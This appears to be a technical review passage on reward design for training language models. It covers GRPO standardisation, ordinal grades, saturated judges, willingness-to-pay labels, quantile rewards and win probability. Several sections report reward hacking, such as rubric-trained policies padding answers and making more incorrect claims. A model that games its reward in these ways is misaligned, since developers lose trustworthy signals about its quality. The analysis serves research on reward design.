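The rewards have the same order in every row. Much of the difference between the first two rows comes from scale, since the second policy drifts three times as far. In the third row, β is higher so that the drift matches the first row, which isolates the effect of spacing. The third policy writes the best answer slightly more often than the first, but it also writes the worst answer more often, because the gap between its top two rewards is three times the gap between its bottom two. The first policy is better on average than the third if the true qualities are 0, 1 and 2, but worse if they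 are 0, 1 and 4.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward only has to rank answers correctly for the penalised optimum to be better on average than the starting policy. For any one prompt, the new policy's answers stochastically dominate the old ones, so the result holds however the true qualities are spaced. The proof guarantees only improvement, and a different spacing of rewards might achieve more for the same drift from the starting policy.

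### Standardising rewards within a group

Many developers train with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to a prompt. The algorithm computes each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

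Standardising rewards removes their shift and scale but keeps their relative spacing. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so training does not push the middle answer either way. Rewards of 0, 1 and 4 become −0.98, −0.39 and 1.37, so the middle answer becomes less likely. With rewards of 0, 3 and 4, its advantage would be +0.39, and it would become more likely.

Standardising also removes differences in scale between prompts, which a developer may want to keep. Suppose seven of eight answers to one prompt each have a mean grade of 3.0 and the eighth has 3.1, while seven of eight answers to another prompt each have a 1 and the eighth has a 5. The best answer gets an advantage of 2.65 in both groups. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a similar problem in a recommender system trained on votes. An item named by one of 40 people could earn the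 same advantage as one named by all 40. In one run, the KL divergence jumped from 0.6 to 47. This was a worst case, since a different model, trained with a control on list length, did not have this problem.

Subtracting the group mean can make poor answers more likely. If three answers get a 1 and the fourth gets a 2, the fourth is still poor but has an advantage of 1.73, so training reinforces it. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the group mean with a fixed minimum standard whenever the mean falls below that standard. An answer below the standard then never gets a positive advantage. They trained models to check solutions to coding and maths problems, and found that this change helped models trained on one subject do better on the other. The method requires a reward with the same zero point for every prompt, which rules out Bradley-Terry rewards.

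### Standardising at each cut

*ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) applies GRPO to each cut in the grading scale separately. It turns a grade from 1 to 10 into a series of yes-or-no labels, standardises each label within the group, and adds up the results.

They were responding to noise in the grades. For each of 1,000 prompts, they had a judge model grade eight answers 16 times each. The median agreement between the 16 rankings was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the standard deviation of the grades for a single answer reached about 4.5 points. In ordinary GRPO, one stray grade changes the mean and standard deviation for the whole group, whereas with separate cuts it affects only the cuts it crosses. This gives limited protection against large errors, because a 2 in place of an 8 crosses six of the nine cuts.

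Patel and colleagues say that their method discards the assumption of a linear reward scale. But by their own derivation, it maximises a quantity proportional to

sum over cuts of (step in reward at the cut) × arcsin(√share of answers above the cut)

The developer has swapped one set of weights for another. The steps remain, equal by default, and the arcsine adds weights that depend on how common each grade is. Raising the share of answers above a cut by one percentage point counts 1.7 times as much when that share is 10% as when it is 50%. The versions that Patel and colleagues recommend also give extra weight to cuts near the middle of the current distribution, which lowers this ratio to 0.7, and add another weight that favours high grades.

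In four comparisons, the better of the method's two versions raised the average score on three benchmarks by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. The results don't include the variation between training runs, and in one comparison the score for following instructions fell from 66.1% to 64.4%. With one grade per answer, the method had a win rate of 57.2% against the untrained model, compared with 54.6% for a baseline that took the most common of 16 grades. Averaging the 16 grades would have been a stronger baseline, because taking the most common grade discards most of the distribution.

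### Rewards above the top grade

This example uses the ordered logit model with thresholds at −2, −1, 1 and 3, and two answers that the starting policy is equally likely to write. The table shows the better answer's probability divided by the worse answer's under the penalised optimum. To make the three rewards comparable, β is set separately for each so that all three have the same value in the first column.

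| Reward used in training | Latent reward 1.5 against 0.5 | 5.5 against 4.5 | 9 against 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean grade | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Probability of a 5 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Latent reward | 2.7 | 2.7 | 33 |

The mean grade (the cardinal reward) and the probability of a 5 (a nominal read-out) both have a maximum, so the policy has little left to gain near the top, whether by really improving or by gaming the reward. The latent reward, like a Bradley-Terry reward, has no maximum. Because the top category is open-ended, the latent reward pushes the policy hardest where raters have provided the least evidence.

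In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate how much errors among the best answers matter. They measure an answer's true quality by its percentile among the starting policy's answers, and assume that the reward model assigns the same set of percentiles as rewards, but possibly to the wrong answers. Every such reward model causes the same drift. The average true quality after training weights each answer's true percentile by e^(u/β), where u is the answer's reward.

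With β = 0.1, a perfect reward model brings the average percentile to 0.90, and one that reverses the order of the top tenth brings it to 0.89. With β = 0.01, the figures are 0.99 and 0.91. Reversing the bottom tenth makes almost no difference in either case. Errors at the top therefore lower the average percentile more as the penalty gets weaker and the policy drifts further. The calculation covers only errors in order, but the exponential also magnifies errors in spacing at the top.

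Zhang and colleagues tested this with *rubrics*, which are checklists of weighted criteria that a judge model marks as met or unmet. They improved each rubric by asking GPT-4.1 what distinguished one strong answer from another. This raised the rubrics' accuracy on pairs of good answers from 40.3% to 47.9%, counting ties as errors. In long training runs on medical questions, the win rate of policies trained with the original rubrics peaked early and then fell quickly, while policies trained with the improved rubrics kept their gains for much longer. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which answers won, but scores on a separate medical benchmark followed a similar pattern.

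In the rubric collections that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something. Training raised the share of these criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share met for criteria about what to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also got longer and made more incorrect claims. These are correlations, but they fit the incentive, since adding material was the main way to earn reward.

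### When most answers get the top grade

A maximum grade limits gaming, but if every answer in a group gets the maximum of 5, every advantage in GRPO is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Judge models often give the top grade. In *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded translations one at a time and gave 28% to 64% of them the maximum, depending on the test set. At 64%, all four translations in a group of four would get the maximum 17% of the time if the grades were independent. In practice this would happen more often, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen judges gave most solutions to research-level maths problems close to 10 out of 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used most of the scale.

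A stronger judge may not help. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) compares two judges from the same family. The stronger one ranked items more accurately but scored them less accurately, because its scores clustered at 0 and 9. It gave both items the same score in half of the pairs, compared with 2.7% ties when it ranked the items directly.

Yang and colleagues solve this by showing the judge all the answers in a group at once and asking it to rank and score them. On a set of difficult translations, this raised Gemini's accuracy from 51.3% to 88.9%, though part of the gain came from breaking ties, which counted as errors. The researchers also trained two reward models for use with GRPO. The one that graded translations one at a time soon gave nearly the maximum reward, while the one that compared them still distinguished between them.

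Yang and colleagues interpret the early plateau as both saturation and reward hacking. The curve alone can't distinguish between them, because the reward would also level off if the translations had become good enough to deserve top marks. Comparing answers directly helps in either case, but the resulting scores are meaningful only within the group, so a developer can't use them to check whether answers meet a fixed standard.

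### Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility proof

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers are collecting the wrong kind of data. They prove that no training algorithm using only binary comparisons can always find the policy the developer would most prefer.

The proof needs only two policies and two prompts. Policy A gives the better answer to the first prompt, and policy B gives the better answer to the second. Two developers could agree about both answers but disagree about which prompt matters more, so that one prefers A overall and the other prefers B. Their raters would record the same comparisons, so any algorithm must return the same policy for both developers, and one of them will get the wrong policy.

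In Whitfill and Slocum's main example, one policy corrects a dangerous medical error and the other improves the style of two answers. The second policy wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far better if the medical correction is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement is worth 0.2.

One proposal is to ask raters how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. If an extra dollar is always worth the same and the data cover every pair of answers, a reward model fitted to these amounts leads to the developer's preferred policy.

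### Whether grades escape the proof

The theorem covers binary choices, so it doesn't apply directly to grades. If raters use the same thresholds for every prompt, grades can settle some cases that comparisons can't. Suppose policy A gets a 5 on the first prompt and a 3 on the second, while policy B gets a 1 and a 5. Each policy wins one comparison. But both policies have a 5, and A's other grade is higher than B's, so A is better however the grades are spaced, provided that a given grade is worth the same on both prompts.

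In other cases the proof's argument still works. Suppose A gets a 5 and a 2, while B gets a 4 and a 3. If grades 1 to 5 have utilities of 0, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, A totals 1.5 and B totals 1.6. If they have utilities of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, A totals 1.1 and B totals 0.6. Two developers with these utilities would get identical grades from their raters but want different policies. Neither more grades nor a cumulative model would help, because another spacing can fit equally well, as Bond and Lang argue for happiness.

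Requiring a grade to be worth the same on every prompt is also demanding, since mistakes matter more in some tasks than in others. Instructions could ask raters to reserve the lowest grades for answers that could do harm, so that grades partly reflect how much a mistake matters. Whitfill and Slocum reject ordinary rating scales because a 5 isn't five times as good as a 1. That rules out treating the labels as amounts, but they can still be used to find cases of dominance.

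### The willingness-to-pay experiments

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgements from five raters. Some raters stated amounts, which they never paid, and others valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement. The task took about 6–10% longer than simple comparisons. In a small separate check, raters agreed with each other about 67% of the time.

The experiments compare two ways of training a policy without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) inverts the formula for the penalised optimum to infer the difference in reward between two answers from how much training has changed their probabilities. It then fits these differences to binary choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. Whitfill and Slocum's version, CDPO, fits the same differences to the stated amounts with squared error.

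On judgements held back from training, CDPO's squared error in predicting the amounts was 55.92% lower than DPO's. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that the amounts contain information that binary choices lack. But CDPO, unlike DPO, was trained to minimise this error. If the amounts and a model's predicted differences were unrelated, each with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, the average squared error would be 2. Predicting zero every time would halve it without using any information. Much of the 55.92% could therefore come from CDPO predicting smaller differences. A fairer test would rescale DPO's predictions with a fitted slope before measuring the error, or compare how well each method ranks the amounts.

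A second experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't judge the methods by money. Raters judged answers to three prompts, then said which of two policies they preferred overall. CDPO favoured the preferred policy in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. These figures count both methods as right when the rater had no preference. This is the paper's best evidence that the amounts help with trade-offs between prompts. It may overstate the benefit, because someone who has just valued three improvements can add them up before choosing a policy. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results.

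With simulated preferences, CDPO reached a 50% higher average reward than DPO. The reward model that defined the true reward also supplied the exact reward differences used in training, so the result shows what perfect cardinal labels could achieve but doesn't show how well raters can provide them.

The last experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the real judgements:

| Test | DPO | CDPO |
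|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer ranked first | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance according to Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, where the difference was mainly style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO does better on important differences and worse on style, as the theory predicts. Its advantage on Arena-Hard, which compares chatbot answers with GPT-4's, is 55% in relative terms but only 2.1 percentage points. The choice of β had a much larger effect than the choice of method. CDPO ranked the preferred answer first 65.0% of the time with β = 0.01 and 34.0% with β = 0.25, which is worse than guessing. CDPO still matched or beat DPO at all three settings, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because the results vary so much with β.

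A developer who collects such amounts also has to choose a training algorithm that keeps them. GRPO divides rewards by each group's standard deviation, which removes the information that one prompt matters 500 times as much as another.

### Training on order alone

Another response to doubts about the spacing of rewards is to discard the spacing. The *quantile reward* of an answer is the share of the starting policy's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. For three equally likely answers, rewards of (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 4) both become 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and with β = 1/3 both lead to probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. *InfAlign* (2024) proves that no strictly increasing transformation of the original reward changes the quantile reward.

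*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses quantile rewards to avoid having to estimate Z, the average of e^(reward/β) over the starting policy's answers. Training directly towards the penalised optimum requires Z, but a few very high rewards dominate the average. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, a usable estimate would take about 10^40 answers. Quantile rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when there are no ties, so Z equals β(e^(1/β) − 1).

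On programming problems, code from models trained with Matrenok and colleagues' quantile reward method passed 32.7% of tests on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 26.1% for REBEL, which uses raw differences in reward. The methods also differ in other ways, so the result doesn't show how much discarding the spacing contributed. Developers can also reshape the quantile reward afterwards, so they choose the spacing explicitly.

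*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar change to GRPO by ranking the answers in each group and assigning evenly spaced advantages, from 2 for the best to −2 for the worst. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained with each method, GPT-5 preferred the GOPO answers in about 57% of summarisation comparisons and 53% of chat comparisons, averaged over training steps and sampling settings.

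The comparison isn't entirely fair to GRPO, because Choi and colleagues' rule makes larger updates. In a group of eight, the average squared advantage is 1.71 under their rule and 1 under GRPO. They acknowledge that their policy drifts faster from its starting point. It reached GRPO's best reward in about half as many steps, but at that point its win rate against the final GRPO policy was only slightly above 50%. Rescaling the ranks to give the same average squared advantage, or comparing the policies at equal drift, would show whether ranking itself helps.

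### Win probability and its price

*Win probability*, the chance that a rater prefers the answer to a typical answer from a reference policy, is a reward with a clearer meaning. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) estimates it from a Bradley-Terry model by averaging σ(answer's reward − reference answer's reward) over several reference answers. This estimate still depends on the spacing of the original rewards, but a developer can check it against raters' actual votes.

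*Preference learning made easy* (2025) places win probability and the ordinary Bradley-Terry reward in one family of objectives. The win-probability objective averages the probability of winning, and the Bradley-Terry objective averages its log-odds. Raising a win rate from 98% to 99.9% increases the win-probability objective about a fifth as much as raising one from 50% to 60%, but it increases the Bradley-Terry objective about seven times as much. Training on win probability therefore puts little pressure on the policy to reach extreme rewards.

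Average reward and win probability can rank policies differently even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example with three answers, whose rewards are 0, 0.69 and 2.20. One policy always writes the middle answer, while another writes the worst answer two thirds of the time and the best answer one third of the time. The second policy has the higher average reward, 0.73 against 0.69, but it loses 50.5% of comparisons with the first. Ranking by win probability ignores how much better the best answer is, which is a disadvantage if the rewards are right but helps if they are unreliable.

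Quantiles and ranks have a similar drawback within each prompt. If the starting policy's answers differ only in punctuation, the quantile reward still runs from 0 to 1, just as it does when some of the answers are dangerous. Quantile rewards are also capped at 1, so an answer better than every reference answer gets a 1 no matter how much better it is. The developer therefore has to replace the reference answers as the policy improves. If the original reward is a grade and 40% of the reference answers have a 5, every answer with a 5 gets the same quantile, and ranking can't recover the differences between them.

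Win rates calculated within a group of new answers avoid that ceiling, but they always average one half. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) explains that such rewards only move credit between answers. The average reward therefore stays the same whether the policy is improving or getting worse, so the developer needs a fixed set of reference answers to tell which.
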